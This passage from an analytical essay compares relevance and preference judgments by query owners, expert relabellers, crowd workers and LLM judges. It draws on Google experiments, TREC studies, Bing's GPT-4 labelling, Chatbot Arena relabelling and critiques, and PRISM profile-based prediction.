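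Many assessors never completed their tasks, and the researchers could use only queries judged by the owner and at least one outsider, which left 39% to 55% of the queries, depending on the experiment. Owners who responded may have been more conscientious than those who didn't, or may have remembered their searches better, so the average owner's advantage could be smaller than the one measured. But the sample may also understate that advantage, because the researchers had asked people not to submit highly personal queries, where an owner's knowledge probably matters most. The queries contained about half as many spelling errors as ordinary Google queries.

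Owners may have chosen some lists because they looked familiar. They had already run these queries on Google, and the better list in Experiments 2, 3 and 5 was Google's top ten. The researchers designed Experiment 1 to avoid this problem by replacing every result after the first in both lists. Owners still did significantly better, so familiarity can't be the whole explanation. Experiment 4 also avoided this problem, but its gap was too small to distinguish from chance.

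### How many outsiders an owner is worth

A company with better judges needs fewer judgments to detect a change in quality. If n judgments have mean score m and standard deviation s, the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96s/√n on either side of m, so it excludes zero once n exceeds (1.96s/m)². Chouldechova and Mease calculated this minimum for owners and outsiders, using one owner judgment and one outsider judgment per query. The last column is the outsiders' minimum divided by the owners'.

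| Experiment | Owners needed | Outsiders needed | Reduction | Outsiders per owner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 24 | 21% | 1.3 |
| 2 | 191 | 322 | 41% | 1.7 |
| 3 | 60 | 60 | 0% | 1.0 |
| 4 | 1,381 | 1,545 | 11% | 1.1 |
| 5 | 24 | 43 | 44% | 1.8 |

Because n depends on the square of m, the same gap saves a larger share of judgments when the change is subtle. Raising the mean score from 0.05 to 0.06 cuts the number of judgments needed by 31%, but raising it from 0.35 to 0.36 cuts the number by 5%.

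One query owner was less useful than two outsiders in all five experiments. A company that can hire two outsiders for the price of finding one owner would therefore do better with outsiders, as long as their average score has the right sign. It did in these experiments, where the outsiders' mean score was significantly above zero every time.

The sixth experiment suggests that people judging their own queries and outside raters don't always agree. It compared two versions of a real Google ranking algorithm on the 4,420 queries that the change affected, and nobody knew which version was better. Assessors in earlier tests had disliked the change, while measurements from live traffic had been closer to neutral. In the new experiment, outsiders again disliked the change and query owners were roughly neutral, a statistically significant difference.

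This is weak evidence that owners are more accurate. The researchers did not disclose the algorithms or the traffic data, and they concede that their argument can't be convincing without them. They also chose this change because earlier tests of it had given contradictory results, so such cases may be rare. But if the owners were right, hiring more outsiders would only have made Google more confident in the wrong answer.

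### Why rankings can survive disagreement

Chouldechova and Mease contrast their findings with those of Voorhees (2000). In *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness*, she found that the choice of judge made little difference to how search systems ranked. She used data from TREC, a series of workshops run by the US standards institute, NIST, in which research groups submit search systems for comparison. Assessors write the topics and judge whether the documents the systems find are relevant.

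In Voorhees's first experiment, two other assessors judged documents for topics that a colleague had written, and NIST used 14 assessors in all. The assessors often disagreed. One measure of their agreement is overlap, the number of documents both judges call relevant divided by the number at least one does. If two judges each mark 70 documents as relevant and have 40 in common, their overlap is 40/100, or 0.4, which is about what she found.

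She then ranked the systems using different combinations of the three sets of judgments for 48 topics. She compared rankings with Kendall's tau, the share of pairs of systems that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. NIST gives the average tau as 0.938, so on average two rankings based on different judgments put about 97% of pairs in the same order. The results were similar with other topics, quality measures and groups of assessors.

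A simple model explains how both findings can be true. Suppose an outsider reverses the topic author's verdict on a document with probability e, regardless of which system found it. If a share p of a system's results is relevant according to the author, the outsider will mark as relevant

p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e = e + (1 − 2e)p

As long as the outsider's error rate e is below one half, a system with a higher true share p gets a higher score, so the systems keep their order. With e = 0.25, systems whose true shares are 50% and 40% score 50% and 45%. The outsider misjudges a quarter of the documents but still ranks the systems correctly, given enough topics. Because the gap is half as large, researchers need about four times as many judgments to detect it. Errors cancelled out in the same way in the averaged chatbot ratings.

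The scores themselves do change, and Voorhees explains in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* that only comparisons between systems are meaningful. A high tau can also hide disagreement about similar systems, as the high correlation for whole chatbots did. The Google experiments compared lists that were often nearly identical, and more accurate judges are most useful for such comparisons.

Outsiders' errors don't cancel out if they depend on what each system is good at. *Large Language Models can Accurately Predict Searcher Preferences* (Thomas, Spielman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of navigational queries, which people type to reach a particular site. Suppose 20% of queries are navigational, but outsiders don't recognise them and give no credit for finding the site. The figures below are invented.

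| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Success on navigational queries | 90% | 50% |
| Success on other queries | 50% | 55% |
| Overall score from the searchers | 58% | 54% |
| Overall score from the outsiders | 40% | 44% |

The outsiders choose the wrong system.

Bailey, Craswell and colleagues (2008), in *Relevance assessment*, looked for such errors by comparing three kinds of judge. Gold judges had written the topics and were experts in the task, silver judges were experts who hadn't written the topics, and bronze judges were neither. This let them separate the effect of writing a topic from the effect of expertise. Agreement between the groups was low, although silver judges agreed with gold judges more than bronze judges did. Changing the group of judges caused small but consistent differences in the systems' scores and rankings, and they concluded that bronze judges may not be an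 adequate substitute for gold ones. This is compatible with Voorhees's finding, since a few systems can change places without lowering tau much, but a developer choosing between those systems would get different answers from different groups of judges.

### Real searches and newer systems

TREC assessors write topics for testing, so they may have no personal need for the answers. In *A Comparison of Primary and Secondary Relevance Judgements for Real-Life Topics*, Wakeling, Halvey and colleagues (2016) used people's real searches instead. Twenty people, mostly staff and students at the University of Sheffield, each described two searches they had made or were about to make. One had a single clear answer, such as the year the Vienna State Opera House was completed, and the other was open-ended, such as what caused the 2008 recession. Each person judged 15 web pages for each of six searches,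 their own two and four from other people.

For 16 of the searches, the researchers could compare the owner's judgments with those of five outsiders. An outsider agreed with the owner on 79% of pages, or 84% for searches with a clear answer and 75% for open-ended ones. Overlap was 0.61, much higher than at TREC. Fleiss' kappa was 0.545 for the owner and outsiders together and 0.526 for the outsiders alone, so owners differed from outsiders no more than outsiders differed from each other.

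The owners' descriptions probably helped. They averaged about 86 words and included what would make a page relevant, and outsiders reread them more than three times as often as owners did. Outsiders also took about 28% longer per word and were less confident in their judgments. Knowing more about the subject didn't bring their judgments significantly closer to the owner's.

A majority vote of the five outsiders also matched the owner on 79% of pages, no better than a single outsider. If the outsiders had made independent errors at the same rate on every page, the majority would have matched the owner about 93% of the time, so they must often have disagreed with the owner on the same pages. Some owners considered whether a page told them anything new, which outsiders could not know. The owners' inconsistency could also explain part of the shortfall, but the study had no retest to measure it.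 The comparison covers only 240 pages.

Parry, Fröbe and colleagues (2025), in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections*, repeated Voorhees's experiment on a newer TREC collection, which has 43 real Bing queries and no descriptions of what the searchers wanted. Eight academics judged the documents again on the original four-grade scale, with two judges for each query. Cohen's kappa between the new and original judges was only 0.11 to 0.19 on the four grades, and about 0.3 when the researchers reduced the grades to relevant or not relevant. One judge imagined that the query "types of dysarthria from cerebral palsy" came from a patient's sibling who wanted to know what to expect, while the other imagined someone with medical knowledge. Still, tau between the old and new rankings of systems was 0.88 to 0.90, so about 94% or 95% of pairs kept their order.

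Neither set of judges had written the queries, so the stable rankings show that one group of outsiders can replace another. Both groups could still have misunderstood the searchers in the same way.

Parry and colleagues also found a limit to this stability. They ranked documents by the new judges' grades, as if the judges were search systems, and scored the rankings against the original judgments. The best combination of their grades scored 0.81 out of 1 on a standard measure of ranking quality, and the best search systems already score 0.78 to 0.80. At that level, the judgments can't distinguish a better system from one that happens to match the original judge's interpretation. Systems based on language models changed rank most when the judges changed.

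### Choosing an LLM judge by its agreement with searchers

Thomas and colleagues at Microsoft used searchers' own ratings to choose a language model as an outside rater. They collected ratings mainly from employees and contractors during their normal searches, along with feedback from the public. People marked results as good, neutral or bad at or near the time they needed them, with the full results page in view. This gave about 2.5 million pairs of results, from around 50 countries, in which the searcher had preferred one result to the other. The researchers then looked for the model and instructions whose ratings best predicted these preferences.

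| Judge | Accuracy relative to typical crowd workers | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| Typical crowd workers | – | 1 |
| Best crowd workers, with training and close supervision | +19% | 5 |
| Microsoft employees | +24% | 8 |
| GPT-4 | +28% | 1/20 |

Microsoft published only relative accuracy. If typical crowd workers had correctly predicted the searcher's preference on 60% of pairs, for example, GPT-4 would have done so on about 77%. The company has used language models, alongside expert human labellers, for most of these evaluations since late 2022. When it retrained parts of its ranking system on the model's labels and changed nothing else, results improved as much as they normally do in about six months.

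GPT-4 had no more access to the searchers' thoughts than the employees did. Its advantage may have come from wider knowledge and never getting tired or careless. If so, much of the gap between searchers and hired labellers came from the labellers' mistakes, not from information only the searchers had.

The choice of instructions had a large effect on agreement. In a separate test on TREC data, Thomas and colleagues compared the model's ratings with those of the assessors who had written the topics. Asking the model to rate how well a page fitted the topic and how trustworthy it was before grading it overall raised kappa by 0.21 on average. Telling the model that it was a search quality rater lowered kappa by 0.04. Across 42 rewordings of one set of instructions, kappa ranged from 0.50 to 0.72, and the researchers couldn't tell from the wording which would do well. A company would therefore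 need real searchers' ratings, or something close to them, to choose the best version.

The best-scoring of many versions of the instructions may be less accurate than its score suggests, because part of the score may be luck. Thomas and colleagues checked this on the TREC data by choosing instructions on a random half of the documents and testing them on the other half. They repeated this 1,000 times, and the chosen instructions beat the plainest ones every time.

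The TREC test also shows that errors don't always cancel. When the researchers ranked 110 systems using the model's labels and then the assessors', tau between the two rankings was 0.77 to 0.86. When they ranked the 250 queries in the same two ways, by how badly the systems had handled them, tau was only 0.42 to 0.44. This is partly because many queries had similar scores, but errors are also less likely to cancel within a single query than across 250.

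The Bing comparison probably makes GPT-4 look better than it would on ordinary queries. The test pairs came with a description of what the searcher needed, and Thomas and colleagues expect the labels to be less accurate without one. They also warn that an LLM judge may favour search systems that also use language models. Its errors would then differ between systems and wouldn't cancel out. Parry and colleagues found instability in such systems when they changed the human judges, which makes this a practical concern, although they didn't test an LLM judge.

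## Chatbot Arena votes relabelled by experts

Microsoft could compare its labellers with real searchers because it had collected the searchers' own ratings. For AI assistants, Chatbot Arena has publicly collected users' ratings since 2023 and has recorded well over a million votes. In three studies, researchers had experts judge some of the same pairs of responses.

### How a user casts a vote

Anyone can use Arena for free, and the site chooses which two models respond. Visitors can vote straight away or keep talking to both models until one seems better. They can choose the left response, the right response, a tie or "both are bad". To keep the models anonymous, the site filters out conversations that mention a model or its maker. It then fits the Bradley-Terry model to the votes and ranks the models by the resulting scores.

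Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) reported in *Chatbot Arena* that the site had gathered about 240,000 votes from 90,000 users by January 2024. Conversations averaged 1.3 turns, so most people voted after one exchange. Chiang and colleagues expect most voters to be hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models. Some presumably ask questions to test the models and have no use for the answers. An outside rater hardly needs to know such a voter's circumstances, so Arena probably understates how much missing context contributes to the gap between users' and outside raters' ratings.

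Many votes don't name a winner. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) reports that 18.7% of the 1.8 million Arena comparisons between May 2023 and August 2024 ended in a tie and 17.0% in "both are bad". A study that considers only votes for one side therefore leaves out about a third of all votes.

### What the experts chose

Chiang and colleagues randomly sampled battles that paired GPT-4 Turbo with one of two weaker models, Meta's Llama 2 13B or OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. The experts, graduate students at UC Berkeley, judged each pair of responses blind. They used search engines to check facts and took three to five minutes per battle on average.

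*VisionArena* (Chou, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) covers Arena conversations that included a picture. Three PhD students labelled 100 of these battles by their own preference.

Zhuo, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *BIGCODEARENA*, built a version of the site for programming requests, where users can run the code from both models before they vote. Two people with more than five years of programming experience relabelled 470 sessions blind. They had to run all the code and vote within ten minutes.

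| Study | Battles | User and expert agree | Two experts agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | 160 | 72.8% and 77.8% | 89.8% |
| Chiang and colleagues, GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 160 | 73.8% and 83.1% | 79.4% |
| Chou and colleagues, ties left out | 100 | 72% | 77% |
| Chou and colleagues, ties included | 100 | 56% | 59% |
| Zhuo and colleagues | 470 | 80.4% and 86.0% | 83.2% |

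Where a cell has two figures, they are for Expert 1 and Expert 2. The average gap between the last two columns is 14.5 points for the Llama battles, one point for the GPT-3.5 battles and three to five points for VisionArena. BigCodeArena has no gap, because its two user-expert figures average exactly 83.2%.

BigCodeArena's users may have agreed with the experts so well because some were experts themselves. The researchers recruited 15 experienced volunteers, gave them detailed guidelines and told them to hold conversations of at least two exchanges. They later discarded every conversation that had fewer than two turns or in which nobody had run the code, which probably raised the volunteers' share of the remaining votes. Running the code also gave users and experts the same evidence, including crashes that a person might miss by only reading two long programs.

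The results also depend on how the researchers treated ties. In VisionArena, allowing ties lowered agreement between users and experts by 16 points and agreement among the experts by 18 points, so most of the drop comes from the difficulty of agreeing on what counts as a tie. Zhuo and colleagues don't state how they treated ties, but they probably left them out, because their kappas of 0.61, 0.72 and 0.67 imply chance agreement of about 50%, which is what two equally common verdicts would give.

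Chiang and colleagues don't state their sample size either. Apart from some of the Llama figures, such as 89.8%, their published win rates are all whole multiples of 1/160, and no fraction with a denominator of 80 or less rounds to 72.8%, so they probably relabelled 160 battles for each pair of models. A few of the Llama battles must have dropped out, perhaps because an expert called them ties. Users chose GPT-4 Turbo in 81.2% of the battles against Llama, which would have been impossible if the sample had contained the usual third of ties and "both are bad" votes. The researchers therefore probably sampled only battles in which the user had picked a winner.

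### When one model nearly always wins

Chiang and colleagues concluded that the agreement rates "validate the decent quality of crowd-sourced votes". However, the battles were lopsided, which by itself produces high agreement.

| GPT-4 Turbo's win rate according to | Against Llama 2 13B | Against GPT-3.5 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 81.2% | 76.3% |
| Expert 1 | 89.4% | 82.5% |
| Expert 2 | 86.9% | 89.4% |
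| GPT-4 as judge | 78.8% | 79.4% |

Always picking GPT-4 Turbo would have matched the users' votes in 81.2% of the Llama battles and 76.3% of the GPT-3.5 battles. Three of the four agreement rates between users and experts are lower than the corresponding percentage.

Cohen's kappa allows for this if the verdicts are recorded as votes for one model or the other. I calculated kappas from the published win rates. Between the user and each of the two experts, kappa is −0.07 and 0.18 for the Llama battles and 0.20 and 0.42 for the GPT-3.5 battles. Between the two experts, it is 0.51 for the Llama battles and 0.15 for the GPT-3.5 battles. These kappas are rough because few battles went to the weaker model, and they aren't comparable with BigCodeArena's, which seem to come from verdicts recorded as left or right. The low user-expert kappas for Llama suggest that an expert's verdicts barely helped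 to identify the battles in which the user had preferred Llama.

The experts usually disagreed with users who preferred the weaker model. Users voted for Llama in about 30 of the 160 battles, and based on the agreement rates, Expert 1 agreed with roughly two of those votes and Expert 2 with roughly eight. Users voted for GPT-3.5 in 38 battles, and the experts agreed with 12 and 14 of those votes.

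That isn't necessarily because the users were bad judges. If GPT-4 Turbo's response is better nine times in ten, even a fairly reliable voter's votes for the other model will often be mistakes, just as a good test for a rare disease still gives many false positives. The experts' own votes for the weaker model did no better on the GPT-3.5 battles, where Expert 1 chose GPT-3.5 in 28 battles and Expert 2 agreed on only six of them.

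### How much of the gap noise could explain

The model of noisy judges from the first section can estimate how reliable the users were. As before, a is the chance that the user picks the response that is truly better. Write u for the average agreement between user and expert, and x for the agreement between the two experts. If all the slips are independent and the experts are equally reliable, the agreement formula rearranges to

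2a − 1 = (2u − 1) / √(2x − 1)

For the Llama battles, u is 0.753 and x is 0.898, so 2a − 1 = 0.506 / 0.892 = 0.567, and a is 0.78. The last column of the table is a² + (1 − a)², the retest agreement that users with this a would show if noise were the only source of error in their votes.

| Battles | a | Retest agreement if noise explains everything |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo against Llama 2 13B | 0.78 | 66% |
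| GPT-4 Turbo against GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.87 | 78% |
| VisionArena, ties left out | 0.80 | 68% |
| BigCodeArena | 0.91 | 83% |

If the people who voted in the Llama battles had judged the same responses again and repeated 66% of their votes, their inconsistency would be enough to explain the whole gap. If they had repeated 85%, there would have to be a more stable cause, such as a lasting preference for a different kind of answer or an error they missed both times.

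None of the three studies reports such a retest. The closest figure is the 68% self-agreement in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, where ten people judged responses to their own queries twice. If Arena voters were equally inconsistent, noise alone would produce about as much agreement as VisionArena and the Llama battles show, and less than the other two samples show. Noise could therefore fully explain the disagreement, but the evidence doesn't establish that it does.

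The estimates are also imprecise. With 160 battles for each pair of models, sampling error is around seven points either way for the Llama battles and nine for the GPT-3.5 battles, so the difference between 0.78 and 0.87 may be due to chance.

The experts may also differ in reliability. Allowing for this leaves a at 0.78 and 0.87, but puts Expert 1's reliability on the GPT-3.5 battles at 0.82, below the users'. In BigCodeArena, the less reliable expert also comes out slightly below the users, at 0.87 against 0.91. An expert's label is therefore not necessarily better than a user's, even when the expert has spent several minutes on it.

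A more serious problem is that the experts may share a way of judging that users don't. Chiang and colleagues told both experts to look things up. Two people who consult a search engine will tend to make the same choices, and the formula counts any user who judged by other standards as mistaken, whether that user was careless or just wanted a shorter answer.

### Do users overlook errors?

Chiang and colleagues found that experts agreed with users 5 to 10 percentage points less often than with each other, and attribute most of this gap to users making mistakes or missing factual errors. They attribute the experts' disagreements with each other to prompts that have no correct answer.

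The Llama battles fit this explanation. Llama 2 13B was a small model that probably made more factual errors than GPT-3.5, and in its battles the experts agreed with each other much more than with the users. That gap almost vanished in GPT-3.5's battles, which is surprising if users and experts differed mainly because the experts' fact-checking caught errors that users overlooked.

Experts gave GPT-4 Turbo higher win rates than users did. This could be because users missed errors and so favoured the weaker model too often, but random mistakes would also pull a lopsided win rate towards 50%. On the estimates above, if GPT-4 Turbo gave the better response in 93% of the Llama battles, users who picked the better response with probability 0.78 would choose GPT-4 Turbo 74% of the time (0.93 × 0.78 + 0.07 × 0.22). They actually chose it 81% of the time. The same calculation for the GPT-3.5 battles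 predicts 85%, but the actual figure was 76%. Users therefore favoured the weaker model more than random mistakes predict in the GPT-3.5 battles and less in the Llama battles, but the samples are too small for either difference to mean much.

VisionArena also fits the explanation poorly. Its experts labelled battles by preference, and Chou and colleagues don't mention any fact-checking, yet there was still a gap of three to five points.

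A direct test would be to sort the disagreements by cause, or to show users the errors experts found and ask whether they would change their votes. Chiang and colleagues give examples of prompts on which experts could reasonably differ, but do not report how many votes involved a user missing an error. Their explanation is plausible for weak models but unproven in general. It also concerns models from 2023, and current models make fewer obvious mistakes. The mistakes that remain are probably harder for voters to notice.

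### Critics of the votes

In a post written after Meta released its Llama 4 models in 2025, Surge AI says it analysed 500 votes from the leaderboard and disagreed with 52% of them. In one example, a user preferred a response which claimed that a 9-inch round cake pan is the same size as a 9-by-13-inch rectangular one, though the round pan has an area of about 64 square inches and the rectangular one 117. In the other, the winning response was wrong about when Dorothy says a certain line in *The Wizard of Oz*. According to the post, voters skim for a couple of seconds, don't check facts and favour long answers with bold headings and emojis.

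Surge AI sells data labelled by skilled annotators, so it gains if developers lose faith in free public votes. That doesn't make its 52% figure wrong, but the post doesn't explain how the company chose the 500 votes, who judged them, whether the judges knew how the user had voted, or what happened to ties. It also doesn't report how often two of the company's annotators agreed, so there is nothing to compare the 52% with.

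Surge AI's 52% disagreement rate is strangely high, since a coin flip between the two responses would disagree with 50% of the users who had picked a winner. If Surge AI considered only such votes, its annotators found no connection between users' choices and quality, whereas experts in the three relabelling studies disagreed with users on only 14% to 28% of battles. If it counted ties as disagreements, 52% is not far from the 44% in VisionArena, but there the experts also disagreed with each other 41% of the time. Surge AI calls the disputed votes "wrong", which doesn't follow in either case. Its two examples show that users sometimes reward errors, but not how often.

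The complaint about long answers has better support. Chou and colleagues added measures of style to the Bradley-Terry model, so that a model's chance of winning depended on its strength and on how its response differed from its opponent's in length, formatting and the number of specific things it named. Length had the largest effect, with a weight of 0.46 for requests to caption a picture and 0.19 for homework questions, so it mattered more where there was less to get right. Arena can remove these effects to correct a model's ranking for its style. Surge AI argues that no such correction can make up for poor votes, and it is right that the adjustment doesn't identify which votes favoured a padded response over a correct one.

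The post also says there is no quality control, but Chiang and colleagues proposed a check that compares each voter's choices with other people's on the same pairs of models. They tried it on 25 users who had typed nonsense or repeated themselves endlessly, and on 25 normal users. At the stricter of two settings, it flagged 13 of the first group and one of the normal users. The check catches some people who vote at random but wouldn't catch someone who skims the responses and picks what most others pick.

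Another critique, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), is about how Arena treated companies rather than how well voters judged. Using two million battles from January 2024 to April 2025, it argues that Arena's policies favoured a few developers, which could tune their models to the site. For example, Meta tested 27 private variants of Llama 4 before the launch. Publishing only the best of many scores inflates the result, because some variants will by chance have had more favourable voters.

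In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena disputes several of the paper's claims. It says the selection bias soon disappears as new votes arrive. If a developer tested more than ten models in parallel, LMArena promises to mark the model's score as provisional until the model has 2,000 fresh votes. The reply addresses luck in the sampling of voters, but not whether the voters were right.

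### Users' rising standards

A user and an expert may also disagree because they judged at different times. Chen and colleagues studied 1.26 million votes on pairs of models that never changed, either because the developer had published a fixed version or because the model's weights were public. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, from an average of 17.1%. The share rose for all fourteen pairs that were often compared in both 2023 and 2024, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

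The researchers describe a voter as having a threshold for what is acceptable and rejecting both responses if the better one falls below it. The share of rejections on a fixed pair can rise because the threshold has gone up, because voters look more closely, or because something other than the voters has changed. They tested several explanations of the third kind. The rise remained after they controlled for the language, subject and difficulty of the prompts, when they looked only at easy English questions (1.30 points a month), and within periods when the site's design did not change.

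Voters tracked for at least a month grew harsher over time, and their rate of rejecting both responses for the same pair rose by 1.90 points a month. New voters were also stricter, by 1.25 points for each month later that they first voted. Over the same period, the models on the site improved. A model from August 2024 would be expected to beat one from May 2023 about 78% of the time. Yet voters rejected both responses in 19.4% of battles at the start of the period and 20.6% at the end.

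Users' choices between two responses were much more stable. In 2024 the stronger model won 66.5% of the votes that named a winner, with no trend over the eight months. Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish relative judgments, which hold steady, from absolute ones, which drift.

An expert who relabels a 2023 battle today may call both responses bad when the user, comparing them with other models of 2023, was satisfied with one, so the two can disagree without either being careless. Comparisons that leave out ties should be much less affected, which is another reason to prefer them for old data. The same problem affects absolute grades, such as the satisfaction scores in the studies of whole conversations, where raters often graded the transcripts years after the users had.

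Chen and colleagues can remove most of the drift by measuring it on other pairs of fixed models from the same month and subtracting it. This cut the average trend for 18 models from 1.40 points a month to 0.19. But the log identifies voters by network address, so one "voter" may be several people. It contains no text, so the researchers couldn't check whether the prompts had become harder in ways that the log's labels miss. As far as the log shows, no voter saw the same two responses twice, so a stable win rate across thousands of battles isn't evidence that any one person would repeat their vote. The data end in August 2024, so they don't show whether users have continued to become stricter.

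### LLM judges against Arena votes

LLM judges are a cheaper way than experts to predict users' votes. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues claimed that GPT-4 agreed with people over 80% of the time, which encouraged many developers to use LLM judges, but later agreement figures for Arena votes are lower.

| Study | Judge | Matches the user's vote |
|---|---|---|
| Chiang and colleagues, 2024 | GPT-4, on both sets of 160 battles | 75.6% |
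| Zhuo and colleagues, 2025 | Best of 15 models, without seeing the code run | 59.7% |
| Zhuo and colleagues, 2025 | Best of 15 models, with results of running the code | 66.2% |
| Messing, 2026 | One model, one set of instructions | 67.0% to 68.3% |
| Messing, 2026 | Average of three models and five sets of instructions | 69.6% to 72.5% |

The drop doesn't mean that the judges have become worse. In the 2024 battles, one model was so much stronger than its opponents that always choosing it would have matched the users more often than GPT-4 did. Zhuo and colleagues also allowed a tie as a third verdict, which makes agreement harder. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) used 4,676 battles between many models, a more ordinary mixture, and left ties out.

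Chen and colleagues found that when two models' ratings differed by at least 20 points, the higher-ranked model won 66.7% of the votes that named a winner. Someone who always picked the higher-ranked model, without reading the responses, would therefore match users on about two-thirds of these votes. A single LLM judge that reads both responses does about as well. The comparison is rough because the samples differ, but it suggests that much of the agreement between LLM judges and voters comes from recognising which model is usually better.

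Averaging helps because errors differ between models and instructions, and partly cancel. When the judges scored each response from 1 to 5, their average matched the user's vote in 72.5% of battles, compared with 67.0% for a single judge. When they chose directly between the two responses, averaging raised agreement only from 68.3% to 69.6%. If users in this sample picked the better response 80% of the time, as the VisionArena estimate suggests, a flawless judge would match them in 80% of battles. A judge that matched them in 72.5% would be picking the better response about 87% of the time, and one that matched them in 67% about 78%. Users are probably less consistent when the models are closely matched, so a flawless judge would match them less often there, and these judges would be closer to that limit.

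In BigCodeArena, the judge models lacked context that users had from running the code and seeing whether the game or web page worked. Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba, matched 58.7% of users' votes from the code alone and 66.2% when also given the output and screenshots. Most of the other models improved too, but InternVL3-78B fell from 57.3% to 46.8%. The screenshots showed only the first view of a program, whereas users could click through it.

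Some of the agreement between AI judges and Arena voters may come from a shared preference for longer answers. Zheng and colleagues lengthened 23 responses that contained a list by adding a reworded copy of the list with no new information. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude preferred the longer response 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time. Arena voters also lean towards longer answers, so a judge with the same leaning will match their votes more often without being any better at telling which response is right.

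## How well outsiders guess what a user would choose

The experts who relabelled Arena votes chose the response they thought was better. Researchers can instead ask outsiders to predict the user's choice, then check the prediction against the recorded one. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". One response offers comfort from the person's faith, and another says that healing takes time. An outsider who dislikes religious language might prefer the secular response, but would still predict that the user chose the religious one if they knew the user was devout.

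Asking outsiders to predict a user's choice keeps their own taste out of the comparison, if they can set it aside. They will still make mistakes because they know little about the user, no description of a person determines every choice that person makes, and users are inconsistent.

### Datasets of users' own choices

Outsiders' guesses about what a user would choose can be checked against users' own ratings in the PRISM dataset. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) describes how 1,500 people from 75 countries, recruited in late 2023, first completed a survey about their background, their values and what they wanted from a language model, and described themselves in their own words. Each person then held six conversations: two about anything they liked, two about something that mattered to them and two about something controversial where they lived. Up to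 four of 21 models answered each opening prompt. The participant rated every reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100 without showing the number. One participant scored the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100.

PRISM contains 68,371 of these scores, each linked to an unusually detailed profile of the user. General rules predict the scores poorly. Features such as length, formatting and refusals explained only 6% of the variation, although the researchers had limited the effect of length by telling the models to reply in 50 words or fewer. US participants preferred their most frequently chosen model in only 45% of the opening turns in which it appeared, compared with about 25% expected by chance. People also disagreed about replies to nearly identical prompts, such as "Does God exist?", which both religious and irreligious participants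 had asked.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues built a larger dataset, Community Alignment, with 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 paid annotators in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Annotators chose between four responses to a prompt that either they or the researchers had written. The four responses differ more than usual because the researchers asked one model to write several responses at once that represented diverse values. In a test on everyday prompts, 60% of sets of four written this way included a response with traditional values, compared with 15% under ordinary sampling. If all four responses are secular, a religious user's choice cannot show that they wanted a religious one. Choices in Community Alignment probably depend more on values than choices in PRISM do, so an outsider who knows nothing about the user should find them harder to predict.

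Neither PRISM nor Community Alignment describes having outsiders re-rate responses to prompts that users had written. PRISM has one rater per prompt. In Community Alignment, at least ten people judged each of 2,582 supplied prompts, but they were all outsiders, so comparing their ratings doesn't measure the gap between outsiders and a prompt's writer. Researchers who reuse the data can separate self-written prompts from supplied ones. *PLURAL* (2026), a study of values in different countries, kept only the self-written prompts, which left 53,988 rows of data for India and 32,648 for Brazil. Its researchers would still have had to collect outside ratings to measure the gap.

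### Guessing from a profile

Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, used language models as the outsiders for PRISM. They gave each model a profile of a real participant, a prompt and two responses, and asked which response that person would prefer. They also tested the models on OpinionQA, a dataset of Americans' answers to Pew Research survey questions, by asking which of two answers a person had given. OpinionQA contains no assistant responses, so this second test measures how well a model can guess someone's opinions. Depending on the dataset, a profile could include demographic details and the person's description of themselves.

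Random guessing is right half the time on either dataset. GPT-4, the best judge overall, was right 73% of the time on PRISM and 63% on OpinionQA. To see how much the profile contributed, the researchers repeated the test with less information. The table combines their published counts for GPT-4 and for Command R+, a model from Cohere.

| What the judge knew about the person | GPT-4, PRISM | Command R+, PRISM | GPT-4, OpinionQA | Command R+, OpinionQA |
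|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full profile | 73% | 72% | 63% | 62% |
| Education, location and ethnicity | 71% | 68% | 61% | 61% |
| Religion only | 73% | 67% | 59% | 55% |

On PRISM, GPT-4 predicted people's choices as well from their religion alone as from their full profile. Dong and colleagues suggest that one response in a PRISM pair was often so much better that almost anyone would choose it. If so, GPT-4's 73% mostly reflects its ability to tell which response people in general prefer. The full profile did help Command R+, which scored about five points lower without it. On OpinionQA, where neither answer is better, the full profile added about five points for GPT-4 and seven for Command R+. The researchers did not test a judge with no profile at all, so the total benefit of the information could be larger.

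### Crowd workers and stated certainty

Dong and colleagues also recruited crowd workers, but only for OpinionQA. Three workers predicted the answer to each of 300 questions, with the same instructions given to the models. Workers and models also rated their certainty out of 100, and the researchers counted a score of 80 or more as certain.

| Judge | All items | Certain | Not certain | Share of items judged with certainty |
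|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, PRISM | 73% | 90% | 70% | 12% |
| GPT-4, all OpinionQA questions | 63% | 80% | 60% | 16% |
| GPT-4, 300 OpinionQA questions | 62.3% | 79.2% | 59.2% | 16% |
| Majority of three workers, same 300 questions | 63.3% | 71.4% | 62.0% | 14% |

Single workers were less accurate than the majority, and two workers who judged the same question agreed about 60% of the time.

The researchers conclude that GPT-4 predicts people's answers about as well as crowd workers do, and better when it is certain. The evidence for the second claim is weak. GPT-4 was right on 38 of the 48 questions it was certain about, and the workers' majority was right on 30 of 42, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 and the workers also judged their own certainty, so the two figures may cover different questions.

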